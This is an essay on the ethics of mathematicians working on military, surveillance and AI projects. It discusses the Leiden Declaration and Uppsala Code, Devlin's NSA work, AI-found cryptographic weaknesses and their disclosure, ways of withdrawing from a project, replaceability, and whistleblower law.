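The first stage is the most relevant to the ethics recommendation. Before starting, a team considers what good or harm the work might do and what would happen if nobody did it. It finds out who is paying, what they want and who will control the result. It then works out who gains, who loses and whether mathematics is the right way to solve the problem. Chiodo and Müller also ask the team to look for both deliberate and accidental harm, and to sort the ethical problems into standard, obscure and totally unexpected ones. The team can set aside time and money for the unexpected problems, which it can't list in advance.

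Most of the other stages help people do a project well once they have decided to do it, which is a serious limitation for military work. A team that builds a targeting system for a war of aggression could satisfy most of the stages by having diverse members, lawful data, excellent documentation and a good emergency plan. Its competence would make the system more dangerous. Only the first and ninth stages would be likely to stop the project, so a team shouldn't give all ten equal weight.

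The method also suits products better than theorems. A number theorist has no users to monitor and no data to clean, and can use little of it beyond the questions about purpose, funders and politics. An engineer who can answer every question still has to decide how much harm is too much, so two honest teams could give the same answers and disagree about whether to begin. Chiodo accepts this, and tells students that no algorithm or set of axioms can identify ethical problems, let alone solve them.

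### Purpose, likely uses and partners

People who ask whether a project is harmful may be asking about its purpose, its likely uses or the partner who pays for it. These questions can have different answers, and much confusion comes from using the answer to one to settle another.

A project's purpose is what the people behind it want it to achieve. This is easy to find out because sponsors usually state it, and it can be harmless even when the sponsor is an army. *Mathematics for Defence*, published by Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, gives the example of testing protective equipment. Statisticians design the tests and work out how confident the military can be that the equipment will withstand what it should. But a sponsor can describe a project by its most appealing purpose, and work done for a good purpose can still be used harmfully.

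Judging likely uses means predicting what anyone will do with the work, including people who steal it. Chiodo describes EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers. The agency kept the underlying flaw secret from Microsoft for more than five years, although it knew how much havoc the tool could cause if it leaked. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published it. Hackers soon used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded about $300 to unlock them, and some British hospitals had to turn patients away. Chiodo advises particular care with tools that are "Hard to make, easy to lose, and devastating if lost".

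The likely uses of a piece of work also change over time. In 2013 the NSA was reportedly completing a data centre in Utah that could hold about 10 billion gigabytes, far more than its staff could ever read. At the time, an engineer who helped build the storage might reasonably have expected analysts to look up only a few records. Chiodo argues that language models now make it possible to read such a collection and draw conclusions from it.

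Almost any mathematics could serve a bad purpose, so it is more useful to ask which harmful uses are likely. A mathematician can look at who already uses similar work and who has asked for something better. A catastrophic use may still matter more than a minor harm that is much more likely.

The Declaration's sentence on external partnerships concerns who pays for the work and on what terms. Read literally, it covers the partnership rather than the partner's conduct, so even an army fighting an unjust war could meet most of the standard by offering good terms.

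A partner's character matters for other reasons. It is evidence of how the partner will use the results, and a sponsor can change a project after it has started. John Baez's DARPA work moved from rescuing sailors to combat search and rescue. It came through a subcontract that he used to support a student, as he explained in the discussion hosted by Leinster. A student who depends on such money may find it hard to leave when the aim changes. In *Sums for spooks*, published eight years before he helped write the Declaration, Harris (2018) argued that mathematicians who cooperate with intelligence agencies face a moral dilemma because they know that others could well apply their research unethically.

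Judging a project only by its partner can give strange results. Suppose one group uses DARPA money to build open software for checking proofs, and a university group with no outside funding builds a system for tracking people. A mathematician who looked only at the partner would object to the first project and approve the second, although the second is much closer to surveillance.

### Whether military work is always harmful

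Strict pacifists believe that killing in war is always wrong, even in self-defence, so they consider any work that helps an army fight harmful. Contingent pacifists accept that a just war is possible but doubt that real armies fight in ways that deserve help. Governments mislead the public about their reasons for war, attacks kill bystanders, and weapons remain in use long after the conflict that justified them.

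The case for contingent pacifism is especially strong for mathematicians because their work is often used years later. Someone who improves a targeting method in peacetime cannot know which government will use it, or against whom. A mathematician who joined a defence project in 2016 could not have foreseen the 2026 war on Iran or the strike on the school in Minab. Mathematicians who refuse all such work do not have to predict which wars will be just.

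The case for defence starts with countries that have no choice about being at war. Ukraine has faced missile and drone attacks on its cities since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Choosing which interceptor to send against which missile is an assignment problem like the one in people-tracking. If every Ukrainian mathematician refused to work on it, Russia would keep firing and more civilians would probably die. A strict pacifist can reply that the attacker alone is responsible for those deaths, but would find that hard to say to the victims' families.

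Supporters of European rearmament extend the argument to countries still at peace, because a strong defence may deter an attack. The argument is weaker for these countries, since many of the weapons that deter an invasion can also carry one out, and a government that feels safe behind its missile defences may be more willing to attack others. Nearly every government also describes its wars as defensive, so a mathematician can't rely on that description alone and has to judge the cause itself.

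In Mathematics Today's *Editorial* (2026), a mathematician at the British defence ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory cites Alan Turing's team, which decoded German messages in the Second World War, and expects mathematics to become more valuable to defence and security. This example is powerful because few people doubt that the codebreakers' cause was just. It shows that mathematicians can do a great deal of good for a country at war, but it doesn't show that mathematicians working for other armies do good too.

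A third position rules out only particular weapons or practices. Its supporters can appeal to treaties against chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines, and to the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. Anthropic took this kind of position when it sold Claude to the military but refused to allow its use in lethal autonomous warfare.

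Judging work by weapons treaties gives mathematicians something definite to check, but countries can leave those treaties. Five European Union countries that border Russia recently left the treaty against anti-personnel mines, citing the threat of invasion. Someone who relied on that treaty to decide which work was acceptable would now get a different answer in those countries, although the mines are just as dangerous to civilians. Treaties are also hard to apply to general mathematical methods, because a fast method for assignment problems could be used in an interceptor system, a bomber or a taxi service.

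The Declaration's call for mathematicians to evaluate the consequences of their work fits case-by-case judgment better than a general ban. If all work for warfare were harmful, they would only need to find out whether an army was involved. But the working group lists warfare alongside oppression, so it is fair to expect someone who works for an army to have a specific reason for thinking the work justified.

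### Keith Devlin's defence of his work

Keith Devlin is a British-born mathematician who moved to Stanford University in 1987, after his university in Britain pressed him to leave during government cuts. He became an American citizen in 2000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he joined an NSA-funded project to improve intelligence analysis. He explains why he agreed in *How do you respond when you are asked to use your expertise*, a column for the Mathematical Association of America.

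His main argument is that "Saying 'no' is not neutral". He thought that joining had a tiny chance of making another such attack less likely, and that refusing would help the terrorists by an equally tiny amount. He also felt he owed something to the country that had rescued his career, and he believed others would use his ideas anyway.

Devlin's mathematics was a theory of what a message means, unlike the better-known theory of how much data a channel can carry. He had developed it as pure mathematics and then applied it in business. He never had security clearance and did not work with live intelligence.

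In a second column, *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics*, Devlin describes two further projects that brought him closer to combat. For the Navy, he worked on processing video from drones over enemy territory in the Middle East. For a shorter Army project, which was meant to give small special-operations teams intelligence analysis in real time, he worked with invented missions that the Army used to train analysts. His own goal was to reduce deaths among troops and local civilians, but he acknowledges that the project as a whole "clearly involved killing people".

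Devlin is right that refusing has consequences, but his argument assumes that the projects made terrorism less likely and did no other harm of similar size. Better analysis can stop an attack, but it can also help an army carry out more raids on worse evidence. Devlin does not describe how the military used his results, and without clearance he may have had little chance to find out. If the projects could have either helped or done harm, refusing would not necessarily have favoured the terrorists.

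Gratitude to a country is a reason to help it, but does not show that the help is harmless. A Russian mathematician could feel the same gratitude to Russia. Devlin quotes Vladimir Putin, who told journalists in October 2024 that Russian soldiers were calling modern warfare a "war of mathematicians".

He also argues that anyone who wants nothing to do with developing weapons must stay away from mathematics altogether. The second column takes its title from *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* (2026), a paper by the retired Manchester mathematician Alexandre Borovik. Devlin quotes Borovik's claim that mathematics "was born as a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control", which refers partly to the origins of arithmetic in Sumeria more than five thousand years ago. Borovik calls the paper a list of declarations rather than a systematic treatment.

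Responsibility depends on how large and close a contribution is, so even if the history is accurate, mathematicians today are not all equally involved in war. Teaching geometry is much further from a drone strike than analysing the drone's video. Devlin's argument is effective against the view that mathematics is innocent by nature, but it does not show that mathematicians have no reason to turn down a Navy contract.

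None of Devlin's research was classified, but each sponsor asked him to avoid writing about it, even in research journals. That conflicts with the Declaration's value of openness, so a mathematician who followed the Declaration's standard for partnerships today might have to refuse such a project, whatever its purpose.

Devlin admired the professionalism and ethics of the officials he worked with, but he considers the current leaders of US national security strikingly incompetent. He still expects the country to need mathematicians in a future conflict, probably under a different government. Someone who joins a project lasting several years may end up working for people they would never have agreed to help.

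### Watching suspects and watching everyone

The disagreement about surveillance is similar. Most people accept that the police may sometimes listen to a named suspect's calls, especially if a judge has approved it. Mass surveillance is more controversial because it covers people whom nobody suspects. Its defenders argue that agencies cannot name every dangerous person in advance and need a lot of data to find the unknown ones.

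Mathematicians are well placed to test this argument. Suppose that a country of 60 million people contains 600 who are planning an attack, and that a program correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else. If an agency runs it on the whole population, the program flags 594 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter. If the agency instead runs the same program on 100 people whom good evidence already connects to a plot, and half of them are guilty, about 99% of those flagged will be plotters.

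These numbers are invented, and an agency could use the program only to decide where to look next. But it would still need to collect everyone's data first. People may avoid a doctor, a lawyer or a political meeting if they think someone is keeping a record, even if no official ever reads it. A later government could also use the same records for purposes the first would have rejected.

Some methods are hard to confine to individual suspects because of how the mathematics works. Chiodo describes a weakness in common uses of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret number while others listen. A small version works like this:

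- Alice and Bob publicly agree on the prime 23 and the number 5.
- Alice secretly chooses 4 and sends the remainder of 5⁴ divided by 23, which is 4.
- Bob secretly chooses 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10.
- Alice raises 10 to the power 4, Bob raises 4 to the power 3, and after dividing by 23 both get the remainder 18.

An eavesdropper who has made a table of the powers of 5 can look up both secret choices at once. Making the table takes most of the work, but it then works for every conversation that uses the prime 23. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, and attacking them requires a more sophisticated table, but that table can also be reused for every conversation that uses the same prime.

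In 2015 a team of security researchers found that many internet services were reusing a few standard primes. They spent roughly a week making a table for one 512-bit prime (about 155 digits) and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. They estimated that a year's work on hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars would do the same for one 1,024-bit prime, opening traffic to about 60% of the virtual private network servers using a common protocol. They suggested that the NSA might have done this. An agency might make such a table to investigate a few suspects, but it could then read a stranger's traffic with almost no extra work.

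A mathematician can accept military work and still oppose mass surveillance. Keith Devlin had worked on an NSA project, but in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, he publicly expressed alarm that 56% of Americans would give up fundamental freedoms to reduce the risk of terrorism (*Keith Devlin as you may not have heard*, 2013).

### A hard case: AI and encryption

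On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of systems designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found other weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. Although the same kind of mathematics can protect or expose private messages, these two sets of AI findings call for different judgments.

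#### The lattice papers

Many lattice systems hide a secret in equations with small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 7 and y = 4, and only the last two digits of each result count. Then 12x + 31y gives 08, and 45x + 23y gives 07. Anyone who knows both results can recover the secret with school algebra. But if the sender changes them slightly, to 09 and 06, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, x = 41 and y = 7. An attacker can still try every pair when there are only two unknowns, but real systems use hundreds, and nobody has published a fast way to recover the secret from well-chosen equations.

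To save space, designers often use equations with a repeating structure, but that structure might also help an attacker. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one of the four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results, and the program Lean has checked the proofs.

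The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This grows faster than polynomial time, which computers can usually manage, but slower than exponential time, which they can't. For a problem of size 1,024, typical formulas give about a million steps for polynomial time (n²), a 31-digit number for quasi-polynomial time (n to the power log₂ n) and a 309-digit number for exponential time (2ⁿ). These figures compare growth rates and don't estimate how many steps the actual attack would take.

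A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new systems.

Publishing these papers was probably right. An attacker would need a powerful quantum computer to use the algorithm, and even then could not break the standards with it. Designers can now avoid the weaker structures and use the three supportive papers to see which systems deserve more trust. Keeping the attack secret would have left people building on foundations that Anthropic knew to be doubtful.

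#### The undisclosed weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) write in their joint statement that the other weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. These weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics of some current systems and have always existed. The companies found them while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

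Official warnings have been harder to interpret. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but not yet practical.

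Digg soon reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (*NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the labs to pause and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

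#### Whom to tell

The stated purpose of the research is defensive. Anthropic and OpenAI say that they test what their models can do before release and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't settle what to do after finding one.

Chiodo sets his students a version of this problem in which the calculation stays the same as they learn more about the people involved. Alice and Bob are exchanging coded messages, and the students discover that an eavesdropper, Eve, can read them. At first, the students want to warn Alice and Bob. When they learn that Eve works for the police and suspects a crime, they want to help Eve. They change their minds again when they learn that the police serve a government with a questionable human rights record and that Alice and Bob may be dissidents.

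Anthropic and OpenAI face a harder version of this problem because the people they need to warn include nearly everyone who uses the internet. They cannot explain the weakness to all of them without also explaining it to every eavesdropper. They compromise by telling people to change systems without describing the attack. This protects those who can switch quickly, but the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so a small company or a human rights group may not know which of its systems to replace first.

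Choosing the NSA as a partner is also a problem. The agency helps protect American communications, but it also reads other people's and is one of the world's most capable eavesdroppers. Its long silence about the flaw behind EternalBlue shows why telling only the agency would be risky. This time it issued a public warning, which VandeHei says came sooner than even the companies had expected. Foreign users still have to trust that it is not using the details against them in the meantime.

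#### Whether to stop looking

Supporters of a pause can cite VandeHei's report that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. The labs have not broken the encryption, but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A finished attack would be the kind of tool Chiodo warns about, because only a few organisations could afford to build it but anyone with a copy might be able to use it.

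Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing research. Nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival could find the same weakness next year, a pause would mainly give defenders less warning. The companies cite her in their statement and also point out that laboratories outside the United States do research too.

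A case from 1977 gives her some support. An NSA employee named Meyer wrote to a professional society to warn about publishing cryptography papers by Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of the key exchange described above. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, the letter seemed to treat publishing such a paper as legally equivalent to exporting nuclear weapons. Hellman's ideas went on to protect people's messages and payments around the world. But he was publishing a way to keep secrets, and the present dispute is about ways to expose them, so the 1977 case supports open research on new defences more than it supports publishing attacks.

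The two sides are partly worried about different activities. Goldwasser's argument best supports research into which systems are weak and what should replace them, while the fear of theft applies most to using large amounts of computing power to turn a known weakness into a working attack. A laboratory could continue the research without building the attack, although it would lose a dramatic demonstration that might persuade slow organisations to change.

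A mathematician on one of these teams would therefore have good reason to keep looking for weaknesses, but also to refuse to build or publish a complete attack while many people still depend on the old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own old systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. Even then, publication could still do harm, because new encryption doesn't protect old messages that an agency has already copied and stored.

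## What withdrawing means and whether it changes anything

A cryptographer who looks for weaknesses but refuses to build a finished attack has withdrawn from part of a project without leaving it. The ethics recommendation does not distinguish this from resigning, but the form of withdrawal affects what it achieves and what the person gives up.

### Ways to withdraw

The table gives an invented example of each form. The last column shows what the mathematician can still affect if the underlying mathematics is already public.

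| Form | Example | What it can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Declining a project | A statistician turns down a contract to test targeting software | The new work only |
| Leaving a job | An employee resigns when her company accepts "any lawful use" of its models | Her future work, but not what she has already built |
| Refusing a funder | A professor decides not to apply to DARPA | Who pays for the next paper, but not who reads it |
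| Withholding data or problems | An expert stops writing problems for an AI developer | Later models, but not existing ones |
| Ending a line of research | A specialist stops improving methods for tracking people | Later improvements |
| Staying on conditions | A contractor will work on rescue missions but not on combat | Whatever the conditions cover |
| Objecting from inside | An engineer tells managers that the target records are out of date | How the employer uses the work |

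A number theorist whose 1995 paper is in a model's training data cannot take it back. A journal could retract the paper, but readers normally take a retraction to mean that a result is unreliable, which would be false if the proof is correct. Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of formal proofs in Lean, release their work under a licence they cannot revoke. The training opt-outs called for in the Leiden Declaration would help with future papers, although copyright protects a paper's text, not the theorem in it.

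This number theorist still controls what she does next. *The Toronto Resolution* came out of a 1991 workshop on codes of ethics, and Science for Peace reproduces it with a list of participants that includes several mathematicians. It asks researchers to follow how others apply their results and to "choose or redirect" their research in response. Redirecting is milder than stopping. Someone who has spent years on tracking methods could turn to measuring how often those methods confuse two people, and would be a credible witness if a police force exaggerated their accuracy.

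Withholding a finished result is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Declaration. The Swedish Research Council's *Good Research Practice* (2011) presents a hypothetical case in which the leader of a group recreating a virus that once caused a lethal epidemic realises that terrorists could easily use the results. A mathematician who found a fast way to factor large numbers would face a similar choice. The Declaration tells her both to follow the principles of open science and to withdraw from harmful work, but it doesn't say which takes priority.

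Staying on a project under certain conditions depends on getting those conditions into a contract. A lawyer could draft a clause that let researchers leave without penalty if the project's purpose changed. Such a clause would have covered John Baez's DARPA project, which moved towards combat.

### What the Declaration took from the Uppsala Code

The preamble of the Leiden Declaration describes it as complementing several earlier calls for action and lists the Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists first. A few researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden met from 1981 to 1984 to discuss ethical problems of research, according to *The ethics of science and scholarship* (Fawcett, 1994). Their fields ranged from natural science and medicine to law and theology. Gustafsson, Rydén and colleagues published the resulting code in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1984. *Natural sciences*, a research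 ethics guide from Uppsala University, calls it perhaps the best-known code of its kind and notes that the International Council for Science suggested it as a possible basis for international guidelines.

The Declaration and the Uppsala Code both leave the assessment to the individual researcher, and both acknowledge that it may fail. The Uppsala Code says this more plainly, calling the assessment "always difficult and sometimes impossible" because scientists do not usually control how others apply their results. It asks each scientist to sincerely try to judge the possible consequences, make these judgments known, and refrain from research they consider unethical. The Declaration keeps the first request as "to the best of your abilities" and the third as "withdraw from harmful work", but does not ask researchers to make their judgments known.

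That omission is the largest difference between them, because the Uppsala group addressed public disclosure more than once. The essay *The Uppsala Code and AI Ethics* reports that one clause gives scientists a special responsibility to assess the consequences of their research carefully and make them public. According to the Swedish Research Council, the Code also encourages researchers who conclude that current or planned work would breach it not to take part and to state their opinion publicly.

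A mathematician who follows only the Declaration can turn down a job and tell nobody why. The employer then offers the post to someone who may know nothing about the problem. If she gives her reasons in public, the next candidate has a warning, and colleagues who know more can tell her if she has misjudged the project. But public criticism is much riskier than a polite refusal, and a secrecy agreement may forbid it. The Declaration doesn't explain why it leaves out a duty to speak publicly. Demanding public statements from people in insecure jobs may have seemed unfair. It does ask that people in industry collaborations be free to speak openly about corporate policies, whereas in 1984 speaking out was a duty.

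The Uppsala Code ends with an appeal to scientists to stand by colleagues who feel they must give up their research, and the Declaration has no equivalent statement.

The Code is also more definite than the Declaration about what to avoid. Its preamble says it is "doubtful whether it is ethically defensible" for scientists to support weapons development, given the hazards of modern warfare. It also says research should not conflict with "basic human rights as expressed in international agreements", so a scientist unsure about a surveillance project can at least consult those agreements. The Declaration names mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy but refers to no outside standard. It adds advice on choosing tools and external partners, which the Code lacks.

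Neither text binds anyone. Uppsala University's *Appeals and codes* describes joining such a code as completely voluntary and not a formal commitment. The Swedish Research Council doubts that individual restraint is the best place to start, arguing that it is usually easier and more reasonable to regulate the use of knowledge than to steer the search for it. This is a fair point about number theory, where one theorem may have many uses, but it is less persuasive about a targeting program, which has a single use.

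### The objection that someone else will do it

Many people who stay in work they dislike say refusing would change nothing because someone else would take their place. How far this is true depends on their replaceability, the degree to which someone or something else would do the work if they refused.

Invented numbers make the objection easier to test. Suppose a mathematician refuses to join a military project. With probability p, the employer finds a replacement after 2 months. Otherwise the project slips by 12 months. The average delay in months is

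D = 2p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 10p.

Three situations give different answers:

- Her colleagues are willing to do the work, so p is 0.8. The average delay is 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 months.
- Her colleagues also refuse, and p falls to 0.1. The average delay is 0.2 + 10.8 = 11 months.
- Her colleagues refuse, but an AI system can do the work and restores p to 0.8. The average delay is 4 months again.

The objection is therefore wrong if it means that a single refusal has no effect. But the average of 4 months is higher than the usual delay. In four cases out of five the project loses only 2 months, and the refusal matters much more in the fifth. In 2020, Joseph Redmon, who created the object-detection system YOLO, stopped working on computer vision because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. Other researchers released a new version of YOLO about two months later, which is close to the usual case.

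The effect of a refusal also depends on whether others refuse. If the mathematician accepts the job, there is no delay, whatever her colleagues would have done. If she refuses, the delay is 4 months when her colleagues are willing to take the job and 11 months when they are not. She therefore has more reason to refuse if she expects others to refuse too, contrary to the common view that one more name on a petition makes no difference.

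Getting p down to 0.1 is difficult, however. If five people are qualified and each has only a 2% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and the average delay is 11 months. If 50 people are qualified and equally reluctant, the chance rises to about 64% and the delay falls to 5.6 months. An employer can also offer more money until someone agrees. Collective refusal works best in a small speciality, where most of the people who could do the work know each other.

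A public pledge can help because each person can see that others will refuse as well. *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers*, a 1998 conference paper by Paldy, a science educator at Stony Brook, reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed a pledge in 1987 not to work on biological weapons. The Leiden Declaration has over four times as many signatures, but its signatories have not promised to refuse anything in particular, so employers can't infer from the list that they will have trouble filling vacancies.

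#### When the replacement is an AI system

The third situation probably overstates the delay an objector can cause, because it assumes that an AI system takes as long to arrive as a new employee. If there is a 0.99 probability that a system can do the work, and it starts within a week, the average delay is about 11 days, even if every mathematician refuses. Leading models already prove theorems that experts could not, so these assumptions are realistic for a project that needs only a proof or a faster algorithm.

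Mathematicians are harder to replace in other parts of a military project, where someone has to decide what the software should optimise, check it against conditions in the field and tell a commander when not to trust it. AI developers still pay experts to evaluate what their models produce.

The AI system's supplier can also refuse, but it can be replaced too. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies within months, although Anthropic's refusal may have caused some delay.

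#### What the calculation leaves out

Delaying a military program does not always prevent harm. If an army will use a targeting program until a war ends on a fixed date, starting 4 months late means 4 fewer months of use. If it will use the program for ten years from whenever it is ready, the delay only postpones the harm, unless a new government or law intervenes in the meantime. And if the program guides interceptors that protect a city, people could die during the 4 months without it.

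The calculation also depends on the replacement being as able and scrupulous as the person who refused. A less able mathematician might write a program that misclassifies an ambulance as a troop carrier, and a less scrupulous one might notice the error and keep quiet. Either could make the project more harmful than if the objector had stayed.

The argument that someone else will do the work also ignores what the objector and the replacement would otherwise be doing. The objector might spend the year on medical imaging, which is a benefit even if the military project isn't delayed. The replacement has to leave another job, and the value of the refusal depends partly on whether that job was designing bridges or a worse weapon.

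Finally, the formula does not apply to a mathematician whose papers are already in a training set. Nobody needs to replace her because the developer has already taken what it needs, so refusing permission now does not delay the existing model.

### Refusing regardless of the effect

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams invented the best-known example used against judging refusals only by their results. George, a chemist with young children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The colleague replies that the job will exist whether or not George takes it, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

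If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer overlooked integrity. George has built his life partly around commitments such as his opposition to these weapons. Treating that opposition as a preference he should drop whenever doing so would produce better results separates him from his own actions. If he declines and the other chemist does the work, that chemist is responsible for it.

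A related reason is that people have a special duty not to do wrong themselves. A judge should refuse a bribe even if a colleague would accept it. If having a willing replacement were a sufficient excuse, anything would be permissible in a sufficiently corrupt profession. On this view, a mathematician who believes that a surveillance program violates people's rights should not build it, even if someone else would certainly step in immediately.

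Critics reply that this is self-indulgent, because the objector avoids taking part but the victims are no better off. The criticism is fair if George could easily have sabotaged a massacre by staying. It is much weaker in the ordinary case, where the benefit of staying depends on a guess about how zealous a replacement would be, and the person guessing has a salary to keep by deciding that staying helps.

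Integrity doesn't settle every case either, because other people may be relying on the work. The Swedish Research Council asks researchers who are thinking of ending a project to consider colleagues who depend on its completion. A mathematician who abandons a half-finished safety check on a system that the army will use anyway may do more harm than one who finishes the check and then resigns.

On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, a person who resigns stops adding to her contribution but remains responsible for the program she has already written. If she knows it misidentifies people, she has a reason to tell someone before she leaves, and probably a stronger one than a person who never worked on it.

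### Leaving, or staying to object

When people resign over a moral objection, the organisation loses the employees who were most likely to object next time. The economist Albert Hirschman described this mechanism in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had noticed that Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even as it lost customers to lorries. The customers who cared most about the service switched first, and they were also the ones who would have complained most effectively.

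The same thing could happen in an AI company. Suppose three of the ten mathematicians on a team would protest if the company extended a logistics contract to targeting. If all three resign over the logistics contract, the company will probably replace them with people who don't mind it, and nobody will be left to protest about targeting.

But staying can also achieve very little. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War and stayed in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections were expected and could therefore be discounted. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty by speaking.

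Mathematicians who are easy to replace have less influence, whether they leave or stay and object. Managers listen to an objection partly because the person making it might leave, and they have less reason to listen if they can fill the post in two months. But a replacement lacks inside knowledge at first. Someone who has read the error reports knows what to ask about and can tell when an answer is evasive.

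A mathematician who stays to influence the work therefore needs a way to tell whether she is influencing it. She could decide in advance which change in the work's purpose would make her leave, and tell a colleague so that she can't quietly revise it later. If she has objected for two years without changing any decisions, influence is no longer a good reason to stay.

An employee can go further and take a concern outside the organisation. Paldy repeats questions that the American campaigner Ralph Nader suggested for employees considering this, including whether their knowledge is accurate, how far they can go within the organisation to seek a correction, and whether to release the information openly, anonymously or by resigning. The question about accuracy may be the hardest for a mathematician to answer, because many projects divide the work so that the people who write an algorithm don't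 see how others use it.

### Who can afford to refuse

In 1950 F. C. Champion, a scientist at King's College London, wrote about colleagues who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Paldy quotes his remark that the public often branded them "little better than traitors". Champion also argued that refusing was not morally easy, because defenceless peoples had so recently died in gas chambers.

For most mathematicians today, withdrawing has more ordinary consequences, but they vary widely with job security and immigration status. A tenured professor who declines a DARPA grant keeps her job and loses some research money. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract may lose the only job offer that would have kept him in mathematics. A foreign employee on an American H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

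The drafters know this. Karthik Ganapathy, one of the sixteen, is a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, San Diego. In the university's *A Call for the Ethical Use of AI in Mathematics*, he describes "a stark imbalance of power" between AI companies and mathematicians at a time of underfunded universities and precarious academic jobs. The Swedish Research Council similarly notes in discussing the Uppsala Code that deciding to stop is especially hard for people who are starting their careers or still studying.

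Senior researchers may be unable to refuse without hurting junior ones. In another of the Swedish Research Council's exercises, a toothpaste manufacturer wants to suppress the results of a study it commissioned. When the researcher objects, the company threatens to cancel grants that support the researcher's doctoral students. A professor who wants to leave a defence contract can be in the same position. Universities could keep a fund that pays students until they finish their degrees when a supervisor gives up a grant on ethical grounds. This would be a practical form of the collegial support in the Uppsala Code.

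In some countries refusal is dangerous. Paldy writes that Iraqi scientists who fled abroad said Saddam Hussein used threats of imprisonment and torture to make them work on nuclear weapons. Russia twice imprisoned the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, who had reported a secret chemical weapons program. Scientists under such threats bear little or no blame for staying. Paldy proposed a code against research that breaks arms control treaties, backed by international bodies that would take complaints, keep names secret and arrange political asylum. This would do more to protect scientists than the Declaration does, but it covers far less, because most of the military AI that worries the drafters breaks no treaty.

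### What the law protected in 2026

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which its member states adopted in November 2017, contains the clearest statement of a right to withdraw. Researchers may speak openly about the ethical value of a project, and if the work undermines human welfare, dignity or human rights, or is "dual use", they also have "the right to withdraw from those projects if their conscience so dictates". The text covers researchers in companies and universities, as well as technicians and students. Under the Recommendation, employers should protect them from retribution and state as explicitly and narrowly as possible any cases in which they depart from these rights.

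This right to refuse is broader than what the Leiden Declaration calls freedom of conscience, which is only a freedom to speak. The Declaration could have borrowed the right from this UNESCO text, but it cites only a different one, on open science. The right has limited practical value, though, because UNESCO is recommending that governments pass laws, and an employee cannot enforce the recommendation in court. The United States also announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

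National laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing, which is different from refusing to take part in lawful work. A US statute protects employees of defence contractors and of organisations with defence grants, including universities, when they report lawbreaking connected with a contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must report to particular recipients, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, so the statute does not protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist. It also does not protect someone whose only objection is that the contract is immoral.

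California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. That would exclude most people who write mathematics problems for training. The Act also requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee worried about a lawful Pentagon contract would get little help from it.

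European Union law has similar gaps. Its whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, but it leaves national security to member states. The AI Act does not apply to systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so there is no breach of the Act to report when a company supplies one.

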